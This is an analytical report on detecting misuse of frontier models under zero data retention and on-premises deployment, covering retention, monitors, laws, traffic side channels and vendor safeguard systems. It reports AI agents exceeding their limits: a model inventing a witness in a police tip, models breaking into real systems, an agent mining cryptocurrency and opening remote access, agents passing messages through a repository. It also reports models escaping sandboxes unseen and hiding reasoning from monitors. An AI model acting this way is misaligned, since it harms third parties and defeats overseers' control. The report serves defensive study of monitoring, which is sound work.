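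The July version of Anthropic's retention page offered no exception to this rule. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can now use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. This option lasts only until those customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in infrastructure they control. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception, for instance after misuse. For everyone else, the minimum retention period is still 30 days, including for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added to the list on 9 November.

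The exception is hard to reconcile with the word "essential". Large companies are attractive targets for credential theft, one of the threats Anthropic cites as a reason to store data. They may, however, be less likely to launch attacks themselves, and Anthropic can choose which ones qualify.

Anthropic also hasn't shown why 30 days is the right retention period. Its stated reasons support keeping data for some period, but they apply equally well to 7 days or 90. To justify the choice, it could measure how long past attacks took to become clear after the first suspicious request, and report how many each retention period would have caught. Judging by Anthropic's own risk assessment, 30 days may sometimes be too short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. Such a project could easily last six weeks. But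 each extra day of storage exposes more data to theft or court orders.

### How weak signals add up

Cross-session detection means finding misuse by combining evidence from several conversations or accounts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An administrator might ask any one of these questions, but together they resemble preparation for a break-in.

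The effect is easiest to see in an idealised case. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is a misuser, and that each suspicious message is twice as likely to come from a misuser as from anyone else. Each such message then doubles the odds:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ messages} = \frac{1}{99{,}999}\times 2^n$$

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

| Suspicious messages | Probability of misuse |
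|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 91% |

After ten messages, a reviewer who opened every flagged account would find about 99 innocent users for each misuser. After twenty, about ten in eleven would be misusers. If the twenty messages are split into four conversations of five and the monitor keeps no record of a conversation after it ends, the estimated probability that the user is a misuser never exceeds 0.03%. The same is true if the misuser splits the messages across four accounts and nobody links the accounts.

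How long a monitor keeps text also affects what it can detect. If an attacker sends one suspicious message every three days, a monitor that keeps text for 30 days never has more than ten of them to assess. Its estimated probability of an attack would stay at 1% indefinitely, whereas with 60 days of text it would reach 91%. The monitor could avoid this limit by keeping a running score for each account after deleting the text, but the score would itself be a record about the customer.

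The table assumes that messages are independent, meaning that once you know whether someone is a misuser, one message doesn't help predict the next. This is rarely true of real messages. Suppose the 100,000 users include 100 security professionals who send exactly the same messages as the one attacker. As suspicious messages accumulate, the monitor can rule out nearly everybody else, but it can't distinguish these 101 people from each other. The probability that any one of them is the attacker levels off at about 1%, however many more such messages they send. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as a signed contract to test the targeted system, which the customer is more likely than the vendor to have.

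Repetition causes a milder version of this. If a user asks each question four different ways because the answers are poor, twenty messages may contain only as much information as five. A monitor that counted all twenty would report 91% when the correct figure was 0.03%.

Dependence between queries can also strengthen the evidence of misuse. Three questions that are harmless on their own may form a sequence that hardly anyone but an attacker would produce, so the sequence deserves more weight than the three questions separately. Best-of-N jailbreaking is an extreme case, because the near-identical wording of its prompts exposes it.

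A monitor that judges users by their message history should count ordinary messages as well as suspicious ones. Suppose 2% of a misuser's messages look suspicious and 1% of everyone else's do. An innocent employee who sends 2,000 messages will produce about twenty suspicious ones, enough to trigger an alarm if the monitor counts only those. Each of the other 1,980 is slight evidence of innocence, and including them makes the employee less suspicious than a new user. But an attacker can then hide by sending many harmless requests. Developers therefore have to test a scoring rule against people who try to evade it, and they need real traffic to know how often innocent users trigger it.

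### Monitors with full access still miss things

Some of Anthropic's worst monitoring failures involved data that it was free to read. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological risks were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. According to ai.rud.is, this gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the logging of what they would have flagged, so there was no sign that anything was wrong.

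Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. It could not have checked without stored content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An on-premises vendor should worry about the same mistake, because a lack of warnings can mean either that a classifier has found nothing or that somebody has switched it off.

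Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff and systems is also partial. Automated monitors read all the extended reasoning and answers from its common agent tools, but sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in this thinly sampled traffic. In a separate case, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of it because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

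During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models reached the open internet and broke into real systems. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that found them until 23 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the review followed similar events at OpenAI and asks whether Anthropic would otherwise have noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that finding such cases afterwards required a scan of 481 million transcripts. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that detection took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, in the cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed that summer.

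In October, Anthropic published an account of further unintended actions on real websites. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the page's form, writing that it remembered someone near the scene who matched the description. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

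Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. If Anthropic had deleted these internal transcripts after 30 days, the record of the tip would have been gone by 28 September.

The tip would also have been hard to catch when Claude submitted it. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general, so a monitor that compared the action with the written rules could have allowed it. To flag the tip, the monitor would have had to read the page, identify that the form went to murder investigators, and detect that Claude had invented a witness. Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic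 calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). Those cases are easier to check against a rule if the monitor has access to both the rule and the action.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Reading the chain of thought reveals little about reasoning that a model never writes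 down.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI instructed a pre-release version to escape with its safeguards off, so the results measure ability, not how often Claude would try to escape in an office.

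Models could also leave specified material out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Results from such tests may therefore poorly predict how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers part of the explanation. Better base models, meaning models after their initial training on text, can do more without written reasoning, and later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI therefore expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A customer who installs a new model can't assume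 that the existing monitor will still work, so somebody has to test the two together.

### What the law requires

Three laws deal directly with incidents involving frontier models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The duties they impose fall on the model's developer. None makes a separate rule for on-premises deployments or requires a vendor to read customers' prompts.

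| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |
| The act's code of practice | The same, with stages for different kinds of harm | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
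| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must track and document serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, which is more complicated when that infrastructure is on a customer's premises. According to an introductory passage in the act, a company can supply a model through a programming interface, as a download or as a physical copy. An on-premises model is therefore still on the market, and its developer has the same duties.

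The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon have signed it. Its safety and security chapter names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must keep gathering information about these risks after release, and the chapter suggests methods such as user feedback, reports from outsiders and privacy-preserving logs. They must report disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, serious security breaches such as theft of the weights within 5, a death within 10, and other serious harm within 15.

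California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including a catastrophe the model contributed to, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law counts a model as deployed when a third party can use it, wherever the machines are.

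New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In California, New York and the EU's code, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. The false police tip caused none of the harms these laws cover, but its dates show how long after an event a report can still be on time. Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the event and 9 days after discovering it, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. A developer that cannot observe an on-premises site may discover an incident much later, or never, without missing any deadline.

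The laws also differ on the theft of a model's weights from a customer's data centre, a danger particular to on-premises deployment. The EU's code would give the developer five days to report such a theft as a serious breach, even if nobody was hurt. California requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Neither makes the customer report the theft to the developer, so a developer that wants to hear about it promptly has to put that duty in the contract.

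## Can misuse be detected from service data alone?

Some misuse changes who logs in to a model, from where, at what hours and how much they ask. A vendor can notice these changes in service data without reading prompts. But a request for something dangerous can produce the same records as a request for something harmless.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Programs that call a model on Amazon Bedrock identify themselves with credentials, and anyone who steals them can use the model at the owner's expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, analysed one such attack. The intruder found working credentials in publicly readable storage, moved through 19 of the victim's AWS identities, used models on Bedrock and started GPU machines to train a model. Thieves also sell such access, as AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains, so one set of stolen credentials may have many users.

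Service data can be better evidence of a stolen key than content. A thief may ask for the same kind of code review as the employee who owns the key, but from an unfamiliar network and program. Service data may also be the only evidence, because Bedrock logs prompts only if someone turns logging on. AWS notes that thieves rarely do so in accounts where the owner had not set up an AI application.

AWS sells a detector based on this idea as part of GuardDuty, its service for spotting attacks. The detector became generally available on 14 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026). GuardDuty learns which models each identity normally calls, from which internet addresses and with which software. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, it raises an alert when an identity departs sharply from this baseline, for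 instance by calling a model it has never used. Unusual numbers of input or output tokens also trigger an alert if other signals are unusual too.

Neither of these alerts requires the text of a prompt. GuardDuty can also warn of prompts that try to make a model ignore its instructions, but only if the customer has turned on a filter that reads the content. AWS rates all of these alerts as low severity by default, and its documentation gives no detection or false alarm rates.

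A simpler rule from the software company Elastic, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, raises an alert when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Both a thief exploring a stolen account and a developer starting a project might do this.

At an on-premises site, most requests come from inside the customer's network, so a request from an outside address stands out more than it would in the cloud. But an intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop has the expected address and software, and can send requests during office hours.

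### Bulk extraction

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distil Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic traced the activity largely through metadata. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular researchers at the company. Request metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

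Anthropic also examined prompts and found, for example, that DeepSeek repeatedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. It has built classifiers to detect such requests. It did not report how many of the accounts it would have found from metadata alone.

The accounts used for distillation averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not many for a programmer who uses Claude all day. Their coordination exposed them, though the companies selling access to them tried to hide it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from other customers.

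Extraction from a single on-premises site would need far fewer accounts. Fifteen accounts with 700 exchanges each would collect more than 10,000 transcripts, roughly the minimum in Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack. A vendor could still look for accounts that start and stop together, but 15 colleagues who run the same program every night would produce the same pattern.

### Runaway agents

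A firewall gave the first warning of a runaway agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of the agent model ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a misconfigured firewall.

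In one case, a firewall detected a problem without any prompts or responses, but the team needed the record of an AI agent's tool calls, which is content, to find out that the agent was responsible. The firewall's alerts recurred at irregular times, and when the team compared them with the model's logs, they coincided with sessions in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to, and had opened a connection through which someone outside could have controlled the server.

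AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes an operation that began on 2 November 2025, in which people used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on customers' cloud machines. GuardDuty detected it by combining signals from several sources. The operation did not involve a language model, so there were no prompts to read.

An agent is harder to catch if it stays within its permitted connections. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses OpenAI agents that were able to download software from a package repository and used the repository to pass messages between separate tasks. A monitor that checked connections against a list of approved destinations would have raised no alarm, because the repository was on the list. Detecting the misuse would have required data showing that the agents were writing to the repository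 as well as reading from it. An operator could record reads and writes separately as service data, but only if someone had thought to do so beforehand.

### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

Suppose a student asks how a vaccine protects against a virus, and someone planning an attack asks how to change the virus so that the vaccine fails. Both questions are about a dozen words long. If the model answers both, the answers might each be 600 tokens long, take ten seconds to generate and have the same cost. The two requests could not then be told apart from service data alone.

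If the model refuses a dangerous question, its short reply is a clue to misuse. Hundreds of prompts of similar length, nearly all with short replies, might be an attempt at best-of-N jailbreaking, or they might come from a program that sorts invoices into categories.

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this a detector could work out from encrypted network traffic. They recorded agents doing 17 ordinary tasks and three kinds of misuse: attacking a web application, writing malicious code, and trying to break out of a sandbox. They then trained 13 existing traffic classifiers on the sizes, directions and times of the packets, the small units in which computers send data. The test set contained 209 runs, 20 of them malicious.

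Four of the classifiers caught nearly every web attack but no cases of malicious code or sandbox escape. An agent that attacks a website has to send scans and probes across the network, whereas one that writes malicious code generates much the same traffic as any other programmer. All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate, but a program that labeled every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate.

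Four other classifiers did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse, so the traffic contains some trace of misuse. Li and colleagues point to repeated attempts to get around a restriction and frequent changes of strategy as signs. However, they split runs of the same tasks between training and testing, so the classifiers had already seen examples of each kind of misuse. The test doesn't show whether the classifiers would recognise a new kind.

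Li and colleagues also recorded traffic on the user's side, including the agent's connections to the website it attacked. If an employee's computer runs the agent and the on-premises system runs only the model, those connections never pass through the vendor's equipment. In that case, the customer's network team would have the best evidence of the attack.

A single site also gives the vendor few accounts to compare. Anthropic could compare 24,000 suspicious accounts with all its other customers. A law firm with 300 users may have two patent lawyers and one person who translates documents overnight, and all three will look unusual. If the firm's staff reach the model through an internal application that makes every request under its own identity, the vendor may see only one very busy account. Comparing an account with its own past won't reveal an employee who has misused the model since the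 first day, because the misuse is part of the baseline.

### What traffic reveals about a conversation

Researchers studied whether metadata could reveal what kind of program a customer was running before they studied whether it could reveal a prompt. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies classify computing jobs using data they already collect for billing, and check the results against what customers declare. It cited classifiers that could tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but warned that they might do worse on the largest commercial systems. At an on-premises site, a vendor could use this kind of method to detect cryptocurrency mining on machines meant for answering questions, but it would learn nothing about the questions themselves.

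In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) went further and inferred what people were asking about from the sequence of packet sizes and the pauses between packets. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but a longer piece of text still makes a larger packet.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of one question, whether money laundering is legal. They put each version about 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained classifiers on most of this traffic and tested them on versions of the question they had not seen. A classifier scores 100% if it finds every target conversation without a false alarm, and about 50% if it guesses. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. It scored 91% on Claude 3 Haiku and 71% on Amazon's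 Nova Lite, the lowest result.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well a classifier would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that it could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For four of these models, though, setting the classifier to find half of the conversations cut the share of correct alerts from 100% to 10.5%. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations is enough to cause that drop. A test of this size can easily miss a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, and at that rate only 2% of alerts would be correct. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) cautions that its figures are projections from limited data.

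The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October, while some others declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer to disguise its length. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk there.

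*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's encrypted responses and infer the topic of 53%. A record of token lengths can therefore reveal content, even though it contains no words.

A routine performance figure can also leak information about a user's prompt. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or rejects the guesses. Operators want to know how many guesses the model accepts, because this determines how fast it runs. But predictable text produces more correct guesses than unusual text, so the pattern differs from prompt to prompt. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. The method was right at least 77% of the time when the model's answers had little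 randomness. With more randomness, accuracy on one of the four systems tested fell to 24%, compared with 2% for picking a prompt at random.

In all of these experiments, the observer was on the network, outside the server. The vendor of an on-premises system could get better results if its telemetry included the same measurements, because the server can record them exactly, without network delays. The random padding wouldn't affect them either, since the server can record each token's length before adding the padding.

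### One field at four levels of detail

If a vendor can tell from a record that a conversation is about money laundering, the record reveals part of that conversation. The vendor also cannot limit this ability to dangerous topics. McDonald and Bar Or needed only some example questions on their chosen topic to train a classifier. With examples about takeover bids, the same method might pick out the conversations that a law firm most wants to keep secret.

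The customer can make the record less detailed, but then the vendor can detect less. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of detail reveals about a prompt. They sent 60 prompts to ten small open models, 100 times each. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summarising, programming and adversarial requests, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. A classifier identified the category 37% of the time from the total size of the response alone, 55% from packet timing alone, and 67% from timing, sizes and the response's other features combined.

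The same choice applies to a record of when the model produces tokens.

| What leaves the site | What the vendor could detect | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The time of every token | Unusual behaviour within one answer, and perhaps a topic | The type of task, and perhaps the topic |
| Tokens and duration for each request | Scripted extraction, or an agent stuck in a loop | A rough idea of the type of task |
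| Hourly tokens for each account | A stolen key in heavy use at night | Who is busy, and when |
| Daily tokens for the whole site | Only very large changes | How much the organisation uses the model |

Suppose a site handles 10,000 requests on a normal day, give or take 1,000. A thief uses an employee's key to send 1,000 requests between two and three in the morning. The employee normally sends 20 a day and none at night, so the theft is obvious in hourly totals for each account, but in daily totals for the whole site it falls within the normal variation. If the thief does this every night, a ten-day average would probably show the increase, but by then the thief would have 10,000 answers.

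Hourly totals for each account are a reasonable compromise for detecting stolen keys and bulk extraction. They still show who works late, but the customer can replace the names with labels and keep the list that links the two. Only the customer can then tell whose account an alert about "account 212" refers to.

There is no similar compromise for detecting a dangerous question that looks harmless. Hourly totals would not reveal it. The time of every token might give a faint indication of it, but might also reveal something about every other subject that employees discuss. A customer that agreed to send these times would give up privacy in all its conversations for an uncertain chance of detecting a dangerous one.

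The vendor could instead run the detector on site, give it the detailed record and have it send out only alerts. This keeps most of the detail private. But an alert that names a suspected topic still reveals something about the conversation to the vendor, and the alert may be wrong.

### Nine true alerts among ten thousand

Because serious misuse is rare, most alerts from even an accurate detector can be false. Suppose ten sessions in a million involve serious misuse, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be correct.

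In general,

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of sessions that involve misuse, $r$ the share of misuse that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags. When $p$ is very small, the result depends mostly on how $f$ compares with $p$. Raising $r$ from 90% to 100% adds one true alert. Cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% removes 9,000 false ones.

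The table applies the formula to a million sessions, ten of which involve misuse. It includes one classifier from Li and colleagues and the figures for adversarial requests from Pouryousef and colleagues.

| Detector | Misuse caught | Harmless sessions flagged | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 85% | 1.1% | 8 or 9 | 11,000 |
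| Pouryousef and colleagues | 71% | 7% | 7 | 70,000 |
| A detector whose alerts are half correct | 90% | 0.0009% | 9 | 9 |

In Li and colleagues' test, 17 of this classifier's 19 alerts were correct. That share was so high because almost a tenth of the runs in the test were malicious. If ten in a million runs were malicious, only about one in 1,300 of its alerts would be correct. The false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on two false alarms in 189 harmless runs.

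For half of its alerts to be correct, a detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 110,000. To be reasonably sure the detector met this standard, a developer would have to run it on more than 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. A cloud provider can collect that many quickly, but a small site may take months. Cloud sessions may also poorly predict how often the detector will flag ordinary work at a particular bank or law firm.

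Combining several sessions from the same account can help, but not if one harmless habit causes every alert, as it would for the law firm's overnight translator.

A large company could feasibly review 10,000 alerts. If it has 10,000 sessions each working day, it takes 100 days to reach a million, and the detector produces about 100 alerts a day. At five minutes each, one person working full time could review them and would find a true case about every 11 working days. If the reviewer instead opened 10,000 sessions at random, the chance of seeing any of the ten true cases would be about 10%. The detector makes the search 90 times as efficient. The reviewer might still miss a true case after a thousand false alerts, especially if the misuse is hard to recognise.

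The customer can do this review without giving the vendor any content, and it knows more than the vendor about its staff, such as who is on holiday. It can often check whether someone has stolen a key just by phoning the employee to ask whether they made the requests.

False alarms matter less if the response barely inconveniences the user. The system could ask the user of a flagged session to log in again with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This would take an honest employee a few seconds in about one session out of a hundred, and it would lock out a thief who had only the password. Cutting off the account automatically would be a mistake, because nearly everyone affected would be innocent.

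Service data can also help a customer decide which conversations to keep. A customer that doesn't want to store every conversation for 30 days could store only the flagged 1%, on its own machines, and delete the rest sooner. This would suit a search for stolen keys but would be risky for biological misuse, where the assumed 90% detection rate has no evidence behind it because Li and colleagues tested only cybersecurity misuse. If an employee with a normal schedule asks a dangerous question of normal length, the system would probably delete the conversation before anyone had a reason to read it.

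## Can software inspect content on site and send out only a warning?

A dangerous question can have the same length, timing and cost as a harmless one, so telling them apart requires reading the text. A classifier, a program that scores content for signs of misuse, can do this inside the customer's boundary, so nobody at the vendor has to. It can keep the history it needs in storage that the customer controls and send out only a safety signal, such as "cyberattack, high severity".

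Vendors already run automated checks under zero data retention, but these score each exchange separately and then discard it. A system that combines several conversations has to keep some record of them, and many customers will not let a vendor keep their text. OpenAI announced a system to avoid this problem on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced another on 1 September. Both companies designed their systems for cloud services, where customers still send prompts to someone else's servers.

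### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. For a lawyer whose firm uses it, the process would go like this:

1. The lawyer's request reaches the model, and the existing checks score that exchange on its own.
2. The text goes into storage. The firm can keep it on infrastructure that it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the firm controls.
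3. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, accounts that work together, or an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
4. If the systems find a risk, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act, which could mean suspending the account. The firm can look up the conversation in its own records, and can choose to show some of it to OpenAI in an appeal.

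OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the keys and cannot read even the text the system flags. But an ordinary classifier doesn't work on encrypted text, so a program has to decrypt the conversations somewhere before comparing them. The announcement does not explain which machines do this, or what stops the program from keeping a copy.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rules for Bedrock in early November did not mention the system. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for software to examine, and eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention instead.

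### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system for organisations that want to use Fable but can't accept Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. It has three options, which a customer can turn on separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption with the customer's own keys, and review by software alone. With all three turned on, it works as follows:

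1. Classifiers check each request as it arrives, as they do for every customer.
2. A record of the activity goes to the customer's own storage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic calls this record "Sealed Safety Data".
3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, meaning everything from the last so many days. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.
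4. Any flags go straight to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Most of these customers accepted the need for monitoring but objected to outside reviewers. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see certain documents, and their own investigators already have clearance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that, in return, customers now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves.

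Analysis may happen elsewhere even when the customer controls the storage. Wells Fargo, one of the banks involved, says in the announcement that it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic also warns that cloud providers may charge customers for reading the stored data and for moving it out. The second charge suggests that, in some setups, the text leaves the customer's account for analysis. A customer would want to know where it goes and what remains there afterwards.

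Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic has not published the length of the rolling window. Keeping it secret makes it harder for an attacker to space out suspicious requests so that few fall within one window. But customers then can't judge how slowly an attacker could work and still be caught.

Customers under this arrangement give up some features for the added privacy. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, they can't submit new batches, which are large sets of requests that the model works through later. On Fable and Mythos, customers that encrypt with their own key also lose structured outputs, which force the model to answer in a fixed format. Other features stay available but fall outside the protection. If a programmer uploads a contract through the Files API, for example, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date. Anthropic warns customers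 not to rely on the system to block such features, so a company has to keep its own programmers from using them.

The rollout was still under way in early December. On 24 November Anthropic's support page said the company was introducing the safeguards, and by 4 December its developer documentation listed them among the arrangements it "now offers". The feature list in that documentation covers only Anthropic's own API. The request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access.

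Bedrock was further behind, with AWS still describing customer-managed keys and customer-owned storage as plans in early November. Eligible customers have zero data retention for Fable on Bedrock until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. If the customer-owned storage isn't ready by then, these customers will have to accept AWS's storage or stop using the model.

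### Who learns about an alert

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the history sits | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses this |
| Where the analysis runs | Unclear | Unclear, but Anthropic operates it |
| Who receives the alert | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer |
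| Who reads the flagged text | Customer | Customer |
| Known exception | Images of suspected child abuse | Unclear |

Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI learns that something has happened and can act on it even if the customer does nothing. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer, and the announcement doesn't mention any copy for Anthropic.

Whether the vendor receives alerts matters most when an attack involves several organisations. Suppose thieves steal one account at each of ten companies and use each account for a tenth of the same project. Each company's history stays in its own storage, so no classifier can read all ten parts together. OpenAI might still notice ten alerts of the same category in one week, but Anthropic couldn't if it receives nothing.

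Images of suspected child sexual abuse are an exception to OpenAI's promise. American law requires companies to report apparent cases, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for its staff to review, even under zero data retention. AWS may also store and review an image flagged on Bedrock to decide whether it shows abuse, and may report it to the authorities. A category and severity alone would not be enough for such a report. Anthropic's documentation says that its older form of zero data retention doesn't cover flagged content or legal holds, but its September announcement doesn't explain how the new system treats either.

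A false alarm in this category may therefore let an outsider see some of a customer's most confidential material. For example, a classifier may flag legitimate images held by a hospital that uses a model to describe injuries to children, or by a law firm defending someone accused of abuse.

### What applies in an AI Factory

In an AI Factory, the customer's data centre holds both the model and the stored text, so a classifier could read everything without any of it leaving. Anthropic's diagram shows the safety checks and any retained data staying on site, but HeadTopics' description of the diagram does not mention alerts or who receives them. Alerts could take the same route as management and updates, which already pass through an AWS Region.

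Under AWS's rules for Bedrock, if automated detection finds a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask about it and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. To enforce its terms the same way on customers' premises, AWS would need some kind of signal from the site that a possible violation had been detected.

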